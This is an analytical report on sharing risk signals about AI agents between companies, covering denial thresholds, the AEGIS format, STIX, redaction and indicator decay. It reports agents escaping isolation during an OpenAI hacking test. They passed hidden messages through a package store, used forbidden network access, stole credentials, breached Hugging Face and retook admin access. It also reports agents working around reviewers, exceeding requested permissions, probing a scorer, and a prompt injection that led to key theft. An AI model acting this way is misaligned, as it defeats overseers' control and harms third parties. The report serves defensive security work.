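Anthropic and OpenAI emphasise different causes of repeated denials. In its documentation, Anthropic attributes them mostly to a reviewer that lacks information about the user's systems. OpenAI is also concerned about the agent's behaviour. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) explains that Codex stops after repeated denials to make the agent less likely to game its reviewer. After each denial, Codex also tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result.

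A limit of three denials is reasonable for pausing an agent, which is only a minor inconvenience to the user if the agent was harmless, but it is much too low for warning other organisations. In some automated runs, Claude Code has no user to ask. When such a run reaches the limit, Claude Code refuses the action but lets the agent continue, so the log may be the only place where anyone could notice the repeated denials.

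Normal denial rates vary enough to change the sequential test. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approves about 99% of requests. With a normal denial rate of 1% instead of 15%, each denial would multiply the odds by 60, and two in a row would push the odds past the threshold of 99. A company has to measure its own normal denial rate before it chooses a rule.

### Whether to share failed attempts

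In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (August 2026), Jacob Krell, a security executive at Suzu Labs, argued that organisations should share near misses. Breaches attract publicity, he said, but outsiders don't see when an agent tests a boundary and fails. Existing systems for reporting software vulnerabilities handle such behaviour poorly, because there may be no flaw to number and no patch to issue. He welcomed SAFE as a channel for sharing near misses. Krell's argument is stronger if organisations have different controls, because a request that one runtime refuses may succeed at a company with looser permissions.

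The objection to sharing denials is that most of them block harmless actions. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how many of its denials prevented harm, but their advice to customers suggests many did not. Anthropic tells administrators to list the systems they trust so that the reviewer stops blocking routine work. OpenAI recommends changing the agent's basic permissions if too many mundane actions need review. The number of denials is also a problem. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 10,000 agent actions led to 720 reviews and seven denials. At that rate, a company whose agents took a million actions a day would have 700 denials daily, far too many to send to anyone else.

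The number of denials in a run is a poor measure of risk. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three cases from inside the company. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. In the third, the agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have disrupted training jobs. Anthropic does not describe any of these as a long run of denials, and in each case the agent afterwards found a safer route or consulted the user. A rule that flagged agents only after four denials could have missed all three cases, and it would also have flagged a harmless retry loop.

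Krell's argument is convincing for near misses like these but much weaker for denials in general. The failed upload is a good candidate for a risk signal because the same agent could make the same choice at another company without any attacker. Repeated denials caused by a missing permission are not good candidates, however long they continue. Before publishing a signal, an analyst should ask what would have happened if the runtime had allowed the request, and whether another organisation's runtime might well allow it.

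## Spotting anomalies in infrastructure

When the installing agent stole a key, the log recorded the order of its actions, the address that received the key and the web page with the hidden instructions. Technical traces such as addresses, domains, software packages, tool servers and credentials are called infrastructure indicators. If another company finds the same address in its own log, it has an exact match and can block the address immediately, even if the two companies name capabilities differently. However, an attacker can switch to a new address in minutes.

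### Traces that agents leave

| Trace | What is unusual | How long it is useful for blocking | Harmless event that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound connection | An agent contacts an address that no agent at the company has used before | Minutes to days | First contact with a new supplier |
| Tool server | The server is not on the approved list, or its tools have changed | Until the attacker moves it or the owner repairs it | A routine update |
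| Software package | A familiar name has unfamiliar contents | Until the attacker changes the file | A new release |
| Credential | Someone uses it from a new place, or from two places at once | Until the owner revokes it | The company has moved a job to another data centre |
| Shared storage | Agents use it to pass messages or data to one another | Until the owner closes that location | An agent saves notes for its own later use |

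The lifetimes are approximate because they depend on how much effort the attacker makes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-39987 update* covers attacks in April 2026 on Marimo, a programming notebook. Over four days, eleven addresses in ten countries produced 662 attack events, an average of about 60 each. An early warning about one of those addresses could have prevented dozens of attempts if that address was also attacking subscribers.

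Addresses on a shared service are harder to block. In May, the security firm Sysdig observed an intrusion through the same Marimo flaw and said an AI agent had led it. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* reports that the attacker used stolen cloud credentials through eleven Cloudflare addresses. Cloudflare's network carries traffic for many unrelated customers, so a company that blocked all eleven would probably have blocked some legitimate traffic too.

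Blocking was even less practical in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises the company's own findings. The agents communicated through more than a hundred single-use addresses at a public web service, so by the time anyone could report an address, blocking it was useless. The service had a good reputation, so a reputation filter would not have raised an alarm.

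For software packages, the usual indicator is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. If the attacker changes a single character in the file, the hash no longer matches. A hash can also miss the harmful part of an attack. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI project whose files fetched a password-stealing program from elsewhere when a user ran them. A hash of those files would have identified the fake project, but not the program, which the attacker could replace at any time.

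Package names have the opposite problem, because they can also match legitimate software. In the April attacks, the malware posed as kagent, a legitimate tool for managing software on groups of computers, so an alert for every copy of kagent would have flagged its genuine users too.

A tool server's address may stay in use longer than most addresses attackers use, because an attacker who moves the server loses every agent that still connects to the old address. A company can record the server's list of tools and check it for changes. Most changes will be ordinary updates, but an altered tool description could contain hidden instructions. If an attacker has taken over a legitimate server, subscribers also need to know when the owner has repaired it, or they will go on blocking a service they need.

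The Hugging Face intrusion relied heavily on exposed service credentials, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which recommends monitoring the accounts that software uses for activity resembling "a very fast, very tireless human". A publisher can't safely send a stolen credential to a whole network, but it can send a hash for subscribers to compare with hashes of their own credentials. An exact search may still miss a credential that an attacker has encoded. At Hugging Face, a simple scan of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze, and staff found the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding.

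### Exact matches compared with behavioural patterns

The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking skills. They were supposed to work separately, but they left messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that the early messages were in files. OpenAI rebuilt the store after an outage and brought it back online early on 6 July. On the afternoon of 8 July, agents began writing messages in folder names instead.

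An indicator for the old files would have stopped working in under three days. A behavioural pattern, such as "agents that should be isolated are exchanging messages through a package store", would have covered both versions, but it would have taken more work to apply because an analyst would have had to decide which files or folder names counted as messages.

How useful an exact match is for blocking depends on how quickly the signal arrives. Suppose the publisher needs a day to confirm an address and send a warning. If the attacker uses the address for four days, a subscriber can block it for the last three. But if the attacker changes address every hour, the warning arrives 23 hours after the attacker has stopped using the address.

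However, an old indicator can still reveal a past attack. A thief can no longer use a revoked credential, but a subscriber may find it in last month's log and learn that its own systems were attacked too. Subscribers can run such searches for as long as they keep their logs, so when a signal expires, they should stop blocking the indicator but keep searching for it.

Attackers can also change the AI model they use. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the operator used both OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude. If one provider had closed the operator's account, the operator could presumably have moved the work to the other. Indicators tied to the first provider, such as an account number, would then no longer have matched. The operator would still have had to break into the utilities'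 systems, so a pattern based on the steps of the break-in could still have matched.

Behavioural patterns also go out of date. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that conventional worms and botnets run the same steps on every computer they infect, so one patch or shared signature can stop every copy. They expect AI agents to vary their tactics and write new code as they go, so a pattern would match less of what the agents do.

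The evidence from July is a little more encouraging. Elastic, which sells security software, compared each stage of the Hugging Face intrusion with its existing detection rules and concluded that the rules already covered those types of behaviour, including credential theft and movement between cloud systems. This suggests that even unusually capable agents relied on familiar steps. However, Elastic made the comparison after the attack and has an interest in the result, and the comparison doesn't show how many false alarms the rules would cause.

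### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or did not act on several warning signs before the intrusion.

The details come from OpenAI's technical report. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board in the package store and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to the store. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the store's software, on 6 July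 and resumed testing the next day.

The following table separates the organisations that held evidence from those that are known to have noticed it at the time.

| Date in July | Event | Who held evidence | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 | About 1,200 agents exchange over 70,000 messages and files on a new board | OpenAI | Nobody known |
| 9–13 | Agents store credentials and attack files in a user's account at an unnamed company | OpenAI and the unnamed company | Nobody known |
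| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the board | OpenAI; the credentials were public | Nobody known |
| 11–13 | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's systems and copy private data | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut off network access |
| 19 | Agents take over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI | OpenAI, after an automatic alert |

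The message-board figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning over six days at OpenAI and found that around 700 agents joined the attack. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

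Hugging Face learnt about the first two days of activity only afterwards. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs on an outside computing service that the agents had used, according to a passage from its technical timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The first action was on 9 July at 02:28 UTC and the last on 13 July at 14:14. noze's daily totals include 3,779 actions on 9 July, before the agents had broken into Hugging Face's production systems, and 7,677 on 11 July, the day they did.

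Hugging Face's security tools produced warnings during the attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company says it discovered the intrusion through an AI system that connected separate warnings. According to noze, the company's later timeline is more critical and acknowledges that the warnings were not connected while the attack was under way. Both accounts can be true if the AI system connected the warnings late.

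Hugging Face first tried to use commercial AI models to extract indicators from more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers, and finished in hours what it estimates would normally take days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Other publishers may need a similar arrangement to send indicators early enough to be useful for blocking.

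Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that an autonomous agent system had carried out thousands of actions from many short-lived computing environments and controlled them through public services. The company did not know which model the attacker had used, and its post listed no indicators.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data. Even after the alert inside OpenAI on 19 July, staff had no indication that the two incidents were related.

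They made the connection the next day through exact matches. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from the account at the unnamed company. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) recounts from OpenAI's security conference presentation that OpenAI asked for the credentials to be revoked and learnt that they already had been. OpenAI states in its technical report that two credentials had already been replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the unnamed company.

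OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models on 21 July. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. The reports by OpenAI and by Wijk and colleagues followed on 26 August, more than six weeks after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The investigators still disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face, as quoted by Schneier on Security, believed that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. A publisher may therefore be right about which account an attacker used but wrong about the motive, and should record the two claims separately in a signal so that a mistake about the motive does not discredit the indicator.

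### What the companies could have signalled (inference)

None of these accounts mentions a network for exchanging risk signals, so any conclusion about what one would have achieved is an inference.

By 5 July, OpenAI had enough evidence to warn others that isolated agents were communicating through a shared package store. Its report to JFrog dealt with a software flaw, but the first message board did not depend on one. The agents used a login that OpenAI had given them, so JFrog could not have fixed the behaviour with a patch. OpenAI had no channel to other companies whose agents share a package store. A warning would probably have helped those companies more than it would have helped Hugging Face, unless it had also mentioned that agents were looking for test material on Hugging Face's site. Agents had used exposed credentials to do this in May, but OpenAI may have discovered that only in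 its later investigation.

A network would not have solved the problem inside OpenAI. Some staff knew about the message board in June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it when OpenAI rebuilt the store in July, so they could hardly have approved a signal about it.

Another opportunity came when the agent posted the 14 credentials on the board, about 19 hours before agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems. Anyone who noticed them on 10 July could have told Hugging Face, which could have revoked them. Hugging Face had an email address for security reports, but nobody had seen the credentials to report them. OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that the monitoring it has since introduced, which covers agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

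The best opportunity for a shared signal came after the attack, between 13 and 16 July, when Hugging Face was extracting indicators. If it had already found the server name and the account at the unnamed company, it could have sent them to other organisations in confidence, without accusing anyone. OpenAI could then have searched for its own server name and might have made the connection up to seven days earlier. The SAFE proposal, made in August, is for a confidential channel of this kind.

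That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it might have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material the earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain administrator access and then reached other parts of OpenAI's research systems. If OpenAI had understood by 17 July what its agents had done, it could have stopped the tests and cleared out the store first. The unnamed company could also have closed the account the agents were using.

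With only the server name, OpenAI would have had good reason to search its logs, but not yet to shut down its tests. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, so its package server might have appeared in Hugging Face's logs for an ordinary reason, such as downloading a public dataset. Two matching credentials and the same outside account made coincidence very unlikely.

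## Writing a signal another organisation can use

Suppose an analyst has confirmed that the installing agent sent a key to an attacker, and the company wants to warn other organisations. In AEGIS, the company would send a risk_signal message, for which the AEGIS Initiative lists five required fields in RFC-0004.

### The five fields of an AEGIS risk signal

| Field | Permitted values | What the publisher must decide |
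|---|---|---|
| risk_category | No list | Whether to name the harm, the technique or the tool |
| severity | No list | Whether to rate the harm that occurred or the harm that could occur elsewhere |
| confidence | 0.0 to 1.0 | Which claim the number refers to |
| trend | Rising, stable or falling | Which period to compare, and whether to use the number of cases or the rate |
| evidence_refs | No set form | Who can open the references, and what they reveal |

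A signal's category determines whether a subscriber's software reacts to it. The AEGIS scoring code, which the AEGIS Initiative publishes separately, compares the category with the name of the capability that an agent requests. The category "credential theft" would not match any capability name. The category "vault.read_key" would match at any company that uses that name, but it would raise the score of every key fetch there, including those in ordinary installations.

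The project's threat catalogue, ATX-1, would be a better source of categories for human readers. A publisher should state which version it used. AEGIS Initiative's *Governance Data* still lists version 1.0, with 20 techniques, although the project had reached version 2.2 by April 2026.

Severity can also mean either the loss the reporting company suffered or the harm the same incident could do elsewhere, and subscribers need the second. A company that revoked a stolen key within a minute may have lost little, but the same theft could be disastrous at a company that took a week to notice. The scoring code ignores anything below "medium" without defining the order of the levels, so engineers must define it themselves. A plain alphabetical comparison would put "critical" and "high" before "medium" and discard both.

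A trend requires a denominator. If the company saw two thefts across 1,000 installations in August and six across 3,000 in September, the number of thefts tripled but the rate stayed at 0.2%. A publisher that has seen a pattern only once must choose one of the three trend values, because there is no option for "unknown".

A reference to the publisher's own log is useless as evidence to subscribers who can't open the log, and the text of the reference may reveal the name of an agent or a customer. A case number is safer, and subscribers can quote it when they ask for details.

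### Why two publishers' 0.8 may differ

Suppose two companies each report a stolen key with a confidence of 0.8. At the first, an analyst has read the sessions, and about four in five of her past warnings at that level proved correct. The second company copies the score from a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary sessions. With that training mix, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a session is an attack. But if only 2% of the company's real sessions are attacks, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of the 1 to 1 in the training data. The odds for this session are then 4 to 49, a probability of about 7.5%.

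The two companies may also be rating their confidence in different things. EclecticIQ's *About STIX 2.1 objects*, the documentation for a threat-intelligence product, refers to "maliciousness confidence". If the rating means confidence that an act was malicious, a signal about an agent that published an internal report by mistake would get a rating near zero, even if the company were certain that the agent had published it.

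Agreed scales help by giving each word the same value for everyone, but two analysts may still choose different words for the same evidence. *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms* (Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues, 2019) lists scales from MISP, an open-source platform for exchanging threat data. "Probable" is worth 75 out of 100 on one scale, as is "usually confident" on another. *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024), training material from CIRCL, the Luxembourg response centre that develops the platform, shows separate scales for the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information, so a report can be marked as doubtful even when its source is reliable.

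A publisher can avoid most of the confusion by adding a sentence that explains the confidence number, such as "0.95 that these sessions were thefts, according to analysts who read them". Others can then check the claim later, which matters because the AEGIS Initiative includes past accuracy in its measure of publisher trust. For now, the number can help only human readers, because the AEGIS scoring code never uses it. A signal with a confidence of 0.1 raises the score as much as one with 0.9.

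### Comparison with STIX 2.1

STIX 2.1 (Structured Threat Information Expression) is the common format for threat data in cybersecurity. It uses one object, an indicator, to describe what to look for, and another, a sighting, to report that somebody has seen it. The table compares the fields that STIX's standards body, OASIS Open (2025), defines for these two objects with the fields that AEGIS requires.

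| | AEGIS risk signal | STIX indicator | STIX sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern to search for | Not required | Required | Refers to the indicator |
| Dates | None in the payload | Start required, end optional | First and last seen, both optional |
| Confidence | Required | Optional | Optional |
| Severity and trend | Required | No field | No field |
| Number of cases | Not required | No field | Optional |

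An AEGIS publisher can therefore send a valid signal that contains its opinion of a threat but no pattern to search for, while a STIX publisher can send a pattern without an opinion. The pattern is more useful to a subscriber, because the subscriber can search its logs for it and then form its own opinion.

Sightings have two features that would suit agents. A count of zero means somebody looked and found nothing, which can help a publisher learn that a pattern is local. The count also covers the threat rather than the traffic it generates. In OASIS Open's example, one infected computer that sends millions of packets is one sighting. Likewise, an agent's retry loop should count as one case.

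STIX also has gaps. A subscriber can report 50 cases in a sighting without stating whether it examined 100 sessions or 100,000. An indicator's end date is optional, and one sample indicator, the hash of a malicious file, is valid from January 2016 with no end date. STIX has standard objects for files, domain names and email messages, but a publisher would need an extension to describe an agent's tool calls.

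The two formats can work together because the AEGIS Initiative publishes ATX-1 in STIX, and a STIX indicator can link to an attack technique. A publisher could describe the key theft as an indicator and link it to the closest ATX-1 technique. Subscribers could then store the signal in security software they already own, although that software would still need a way to search agent logs.

### What AEGIS does not require

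| Missing item | Why a subscriber needs it |
|---|---|
| Affected capability | To find out which of its own tools are at risk |
| Expiry date | To know when to stop blocking or raising alerts |
| Model and version | To judge whether its own agents are likely to behave the same way |
| Number of cases, and out of how many | To distinguish 3 thefts in 40 sessions from 3 in 40,000 |
| A test | To find out whether the problem has already reached its systems |

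The signals have no expiry date, and the scoring code drops every signal after 24 hours. That is much too soon for a pattern of behaviour that may last for months, and too late for an address that the attacker uses for an hour.

A publisher can't solve this by adding fields on its own. RFC-0004 lets minor versions of the format introduce new fields, but requires subscribers' software to ignore any it doesn't recognise, so an expiry date would have no effect until a subscriber's software supported it. In the meantime, a publisher could put the missing items in a separate document and list it under evidence_refs for a person to read.

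### A bad signal and a better one

Here is an invented first draft of the company's warning. It has all five required fields and an extra description.

```
risk_category:  "suspicious agent activity"
severity:       "high"
confidence:     0.8
trend:          "rising"
evidence_refs:  ["acme/install-04/session-88213"]
description:    "install-04 read Examplesoft's setup guide, took
                 Priya Shah's key and mailed it out. Surprise
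                 score 12.3. Full prompt and log attached."
```

The draft is both too vague and too revealing. A subscriber would learn the names of the victim, a supplier and an employee, but would have to read the attached log to work out what to search for. The revised version keeps the five fields and adds the missing items.

| Field | Revised value | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| risk_category | Credential theft after an agent reads outside content | The draft's category could describe almost any warning |
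| severity | High: the key opened live systems | Subscribers can judge whether their own keys are as powerful |
| confidence | 0.95 that these were thefts, according to analysts who read all three sessions | The draft's 0.8 came straight from a classifier |
| trend | Stable: too few cases to show a trend | The draft treated one case followed by two as a rise |
| evidence_refs | Case 117 | The old reference named the company and its agent |
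| Affected capability | Reading stored credentials; sending data outside | Other companies use different names for their tools |
| Model and version | Model A 4.2 in agent program B 3.1; no others tested | Subscribers can check the most similar agents first |
| Cases | 3 thefts in 4,000 installation sessions, 1–28 September 2026 | The draft had no numbers |
| Pattern | An agent reads outside content, then a stored credential, then sends data to an address it has not used before, all within ten minutes; other actions may come between | It replaces the story of one session and the local surprise score |
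| Test | Search 30 days of logs, then check whether each outgoing message contains part of the credential. Before that check, the publisher's search found all 3 thefts and 8 ordinary sessions | Subscribers can find past thefts and estimate the work involved |
| Valid until | 31 December 2026, or until the subscriber changes models if that is sooner | Somebody must review the signal before using it for longer |

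The eight ordinary sessions are among the most useful details because they let a subscriber estimate how many harmless matches it will get. They are 0.2% of the 3,997 sessions that were not thefts, so a subscriber with 10,000 installation sessions a month should expect about 20. Before starting the search, it can decide whether it has time to investigate them. The estimate will be too low if the subscriber's agents deal with new suppliers more often than the publisher's do.

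The attacker's address belongs in a separate signal with an earlier end date.

A detailed signal takes longer to write, which matters during an attack. If the publisher has only ten minutes, it should send the pattern and the test and add the rest later.

### What to remove before sending

The attached log and prompt are the riskiest parts of the first draft. A prompt can contain a customer's medical history or a password that a user pasted in, and the publisher may have no legal right to disclose either. Several methods can protect such information, but each has a drawback for the subscriber.

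| Method | Use in the example | Cost to the subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Delete the employee's name | It cannot search for details that the publisher has removed |
| Aggregation | Report 3 thefts in 4,000 sessions instead of sending three logs | It loses the order and timing of events in each case |
| Hashing | Send a hash of the stolen key | It can find only exact copies |
| Sharing label | Limit the signal to subscribers and their clients | It may be unable to warn a supplier that has the same problem |

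Redaction loses less information if the publisher uses consistent placeholders. If two of the three thefts used the same address, writing "address A" for both shows the connection without revealing the address. The publisher should also describe the hidden instructions on the supplier's page instead of pasting them into the signal, since a subscriber's AI agent might read and follow them.

Aggregation does not hide a victim's identity in a small group. If a network has only one hospital, a report that one hospital lost a key identifies the victim. Even a fully redacted AEGIS signal may identify the victim, because the message around it contains the publisher's identity, and the publisher is often the victim.

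Hashing does not hide a value that somebody can guess. Suppose the publisher replaces an employee's six-digit staff number with its hash. Nobody can easily reverse the hash, but a subscriber can hash all million possible numbers and look for the match, which takes one second at a million hashes a second. At that rate, the subscriber could try all 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address format, in about 72 minutes. To identify a hashed company name, a subscriber would only need to hash each name on the network's membership list.

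A randomly generated 128-bit key, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all would take around 10¹⁹ years even at a trillion hashes a second. A hash therefore protects a stolen key of this kind, but not a name, a phone number or a typical password. Adding a secret value before hashing would stop outsiders from guessing these, but subscribers would need the same secret to compare the hash with their own records, so any of them could still guess the original value.

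A sharing label restricts who may see a signal without changing its content. The usual labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). Red limits information to the individual recipients, amber to their organisations and clients who need to know, and green to the wider community, while clear sets no limit. A stricter form of amber excludes clients. Software can enforce part of these restrictions. For example, EclecticIQ's product lets administrators decide which users may see each colour. But a label can't stop a recipient from copying the text into an email, so a customer's password still needs to be removed.

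STIX lets a publisher label a whole object or parts of it, so a publisher could label the pattern green and the description amber. AEGIS does not require a label on a risk signal.

### When a signal should expire

An address that belonged to an attacker on Monday may belong to an innocent customer by Friday. MISP deals with this by giving each indicator a score that falls over time:

score = base score × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

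Here t is the time since the last sighting, τ (tau) is the lifetime, after which the score is zero, and δ (delta) is the decay speed. A large δ makes the score drop quickly at first, while a small one keeps it high until near the end of the lifetime.

The base score runs from 0 to 100 and depends on the labels that people attach to the indicator. In an example from MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019), a completely reliable source counts as 100 and a highly believable phishing message as 75. With the two weighted equally, the base score is 87.5.

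Mokaddem and colleagues apply the formula to the address of a hacked web server with a base score of 80. The internet provider gives the owner a week to repair the server before cutting it off, so τ is seven days. Blocklists take about two days to take effect, and the researchers want the score to halve in that time. This requires (2/7)^(1/δ) = 1/2, so δ is about 1.81.

The paper gives 0.55 instead, which is 1/1.81, so the researchers appear to have inverted the value. The mistake makes a considerable difference.

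| Days since the last sighting | Score with δ = 1.81 | Score with δ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 53 | 78 |
| 2 | 40 | 72 |
| 4 | 21 | 51 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 |

A subscriber that blocks the address until the score falls below 30 will stop after three days with the correct value, but after 5.4 days with the published one. During the extra time, it could be blocking a server that the owner has already repaired. For the hash of a malicious file, Mokaddem and colleagues choose a lifetime of 60 days and a δ of 0.3, so the score takes about 49 days to halve.

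Expiry can also remove indicators too early. Mokaddem and colleagues estimated a lifetime of five days from a dataset of 583,783 phishing links, then simulated two months of use, in which 40% of removals were premature. They seem to have inverted δ here too, writing 1.3 where the formula requires 0.74. If the simulation used 1.3, links expired sooner than intended, which could explain some of the premature removals.

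People disagree about how long to keep an address. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* reports that attackers use most of their malware control servers for five days or less, but it recommends monitoring an address for a couple of weeks after the last sighting. Keeping an address longer is reasonable for alerts that a person reviews, but riskier for automatic blocking.

Each new sighting returns the score to its base value, so one mistaken match can make an expired indicator active again. In the web-server case, a false match on day six would raise the score from under 7 to 80 and start another seven-day period. CIRCL has proposed lowering the score when false positives are reported, and having each sighting add to the score instead of resetting it.

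MISP's default models cover network intrusions, phishing websites and voice scams, but not sequences of agent actions. A gradual decline could suit a method that attackers slowly abandon as more companies block it, though somebody would have to estimate the method's lifetime from sightings, as Mokaddem and colleagues did for phishing links. It would not suit misbehaviour specific to one model version, which can stop on the day a company changes models and return if the company switches back. For such a pattern, the publisher should tie the expiry to the model version and set a review date.

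## Delivering signals and deciding which publishers to believe

When the company sends its warning about the stolen keys, a subscriber must first check that the message is intact, recent and really from the company. Software can do this, but judging whether the warning is true is harder. AEGIS bases that judgement largely on a trust score for the publisher.

### From sending to acceptance

The publisher puts the risk signal in an envelope. RFC-0004, from the AEGIS Initiative, lists the envelope's fields, which include the message's identifier, its sequence number, the time, a hash of the contents and the publisher's decentralised identifier (DID). A DID is a name that an organisation controls through its own cryptographic keys, without a central registrar. The publisher signs the message with a private key, and subscribers check the signature with the matching public key.

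| Check | Failure it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Somebody altered the message, or wrote it without the publisher's key | A mistake or a lie by whoever holds the key |
| Publisher identity | An attacker uses the company's name with a different key | An attacker who registers a similar name |
| Sequence number | A message went missing on the way | Loss of the latest message, until another one arrives |
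| Clock window | Somebody resends an old message as if it were new | A copy sent within the window |
| Duplicate check | The subscriber counts one message twice | The same claim in a new message |

Duplicate messages are normal because RFC-0004 specifies "at-least-once" delivery, in which a message may arrive more than once. By default, a subscriber rejects any message whose timestamp differs from its own clock by more than five minutes in either direction. It can therefore accept a given message for ten minutes at most, and needs to remember identifiers for only that long to recognise duplicates.

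The five-minute window causes trouble when a subscriber misses messages. If message 1,045 arrives straight after message 1,042, the subscriber can tell that two are missing and requests them again. By then they may be more than five minutes old, so a literal reading of the rule would make the subscriber reject the messages it had just requested. RFC-0004 leaves open whether to standardise these requests. If the project standardises them, it should exempt messages that fill a known gap from the window, and subscribers would then have to remember identifiers for longer.

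A message that passes every check goes either to automatic intake or to quarantine, where it waits for a person to review it. In Article VIII, the AEGIS Initiative reserves automatic intake for publishers with both a high trust score and a verified place in authority class L1 or L2. If the score and the class would lead to different treatment, the subscriber applies the stricter one.

Quarantine can be slow. If a new member reports an attack on Friday evening and nobody reviews the queue until Monday, the warning will miss the roadmap's one-hour target by more than two days. A subscriber could reduce the delay by automatically searching its logs for each quarantined pattern and moving any signal with a match to the top of the queue. The search can run before review because it doesn't block anything.

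A valid signature proves only that someone with the publisher's key signed that exact message. Uber could have validly signed every one of ADR's false alarms. RFC-0004 lets publishers revoke a policy but has no message for withdrawing a risk signal, so a publisher that later found a mistake would have to send a second signal and hope that subscribers connected it to the first.

### Push, pull and replicated logs

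RFC-0004 permits three delivery methods. With push, the publisher sends each signal to subscribers as soon as it is ready. With pull, subscribers ask for new signals at intervals. With a replicated log, the publisher adds each signal to a list whose existing entries nobody can edit, and other members keep copies.

| | Push | Pull | Replicated log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | Seconds | On average, half the time between requests | Depends on how often the copies update |
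| If a subscriber is offline | The publisher has to try again | The subscriber collects signals later | The subscriber catches up from any copy |
| Main drawback | Publishers need every subscriber's address, and can flood it | Urgent signals wait for the next request | Nobody can delete a mistake from every copy |

Pull delivery works poorly with the clock window. If publishers issue signals evenly through the hour, a subscriber that asks for them once an hour will receive signals that are 30 minutes old on average. Only one in twelve will be less than five minutes old, and the subscriber will reject the rest unless it widens the window.

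The best delivery method depends on how long the information stays useful. Publishers may need to push an attacker's address to subscribers, but hourly requests are fast enough for a behavioural pattern that will last for months. A replicated log lets members check later who warned whom and when. However, if a company forgets to remove an employee's name before publishing a signal, every member with a copy of the log will keep that name.

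### A hub or a decentralised network

In a hub, every member connects to one central service. A network of 20 organisations, the roadmap's minimum goal, would need 20 connections, compared with 190 if every pair connected directly. The hub can merge duplicate reports and remove the publisher's name so that a victim can warn others anonymously, which AEGIS messages do not allow.

The AEGIS Initiative rejected a central broker because every member would have to trust a single intermediary. The broker's operator could suppress a warning about one of its own customers, and if the broker failed, nobody would receive warnings.

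AEGIS uses the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. The AEGIS Initiative chose it for its decentralised identities and verifiable records. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) describes the protocol's architecture as of late 2025, so AEGIS would be building on software that is already in use, though for social media posts.

The AEGIS Initiative's RFC-0018, on attestations, describes the route. Each organisation stores its records on a server of its choice, new records enter a continuous stream, and services called feed generators pick out the relevant ones and pass them on. This avoids the 190 connections but brings back intermediaries. A feed generator can't alter a signed record without detection, but it can delay or drop one. Unlike with a hub, a subscriber can bypass a slow feed and query the original server.

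A hub seems better for a first pilot, when members are few and worried about embarrassment. Decentralisation becomes more valuable as the network grows and the hub's operator gains more power over it.

### The OpenID Shared Signals Framework

The Shared Signals Framework (SSF) is an existing standard for exchanging security events between organisations. The OpenID Foundation's *Shared Signals Working Group* explains that common login systems check a user's access at login, but the session may then last for several days. With SSF, one organisation (the transmitter) can tell another (the receiver) what has changed since login by sending a stream of security event tokens, each identifying the user, device or session concerned. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines events about sessions, such as a decision to revoke one.

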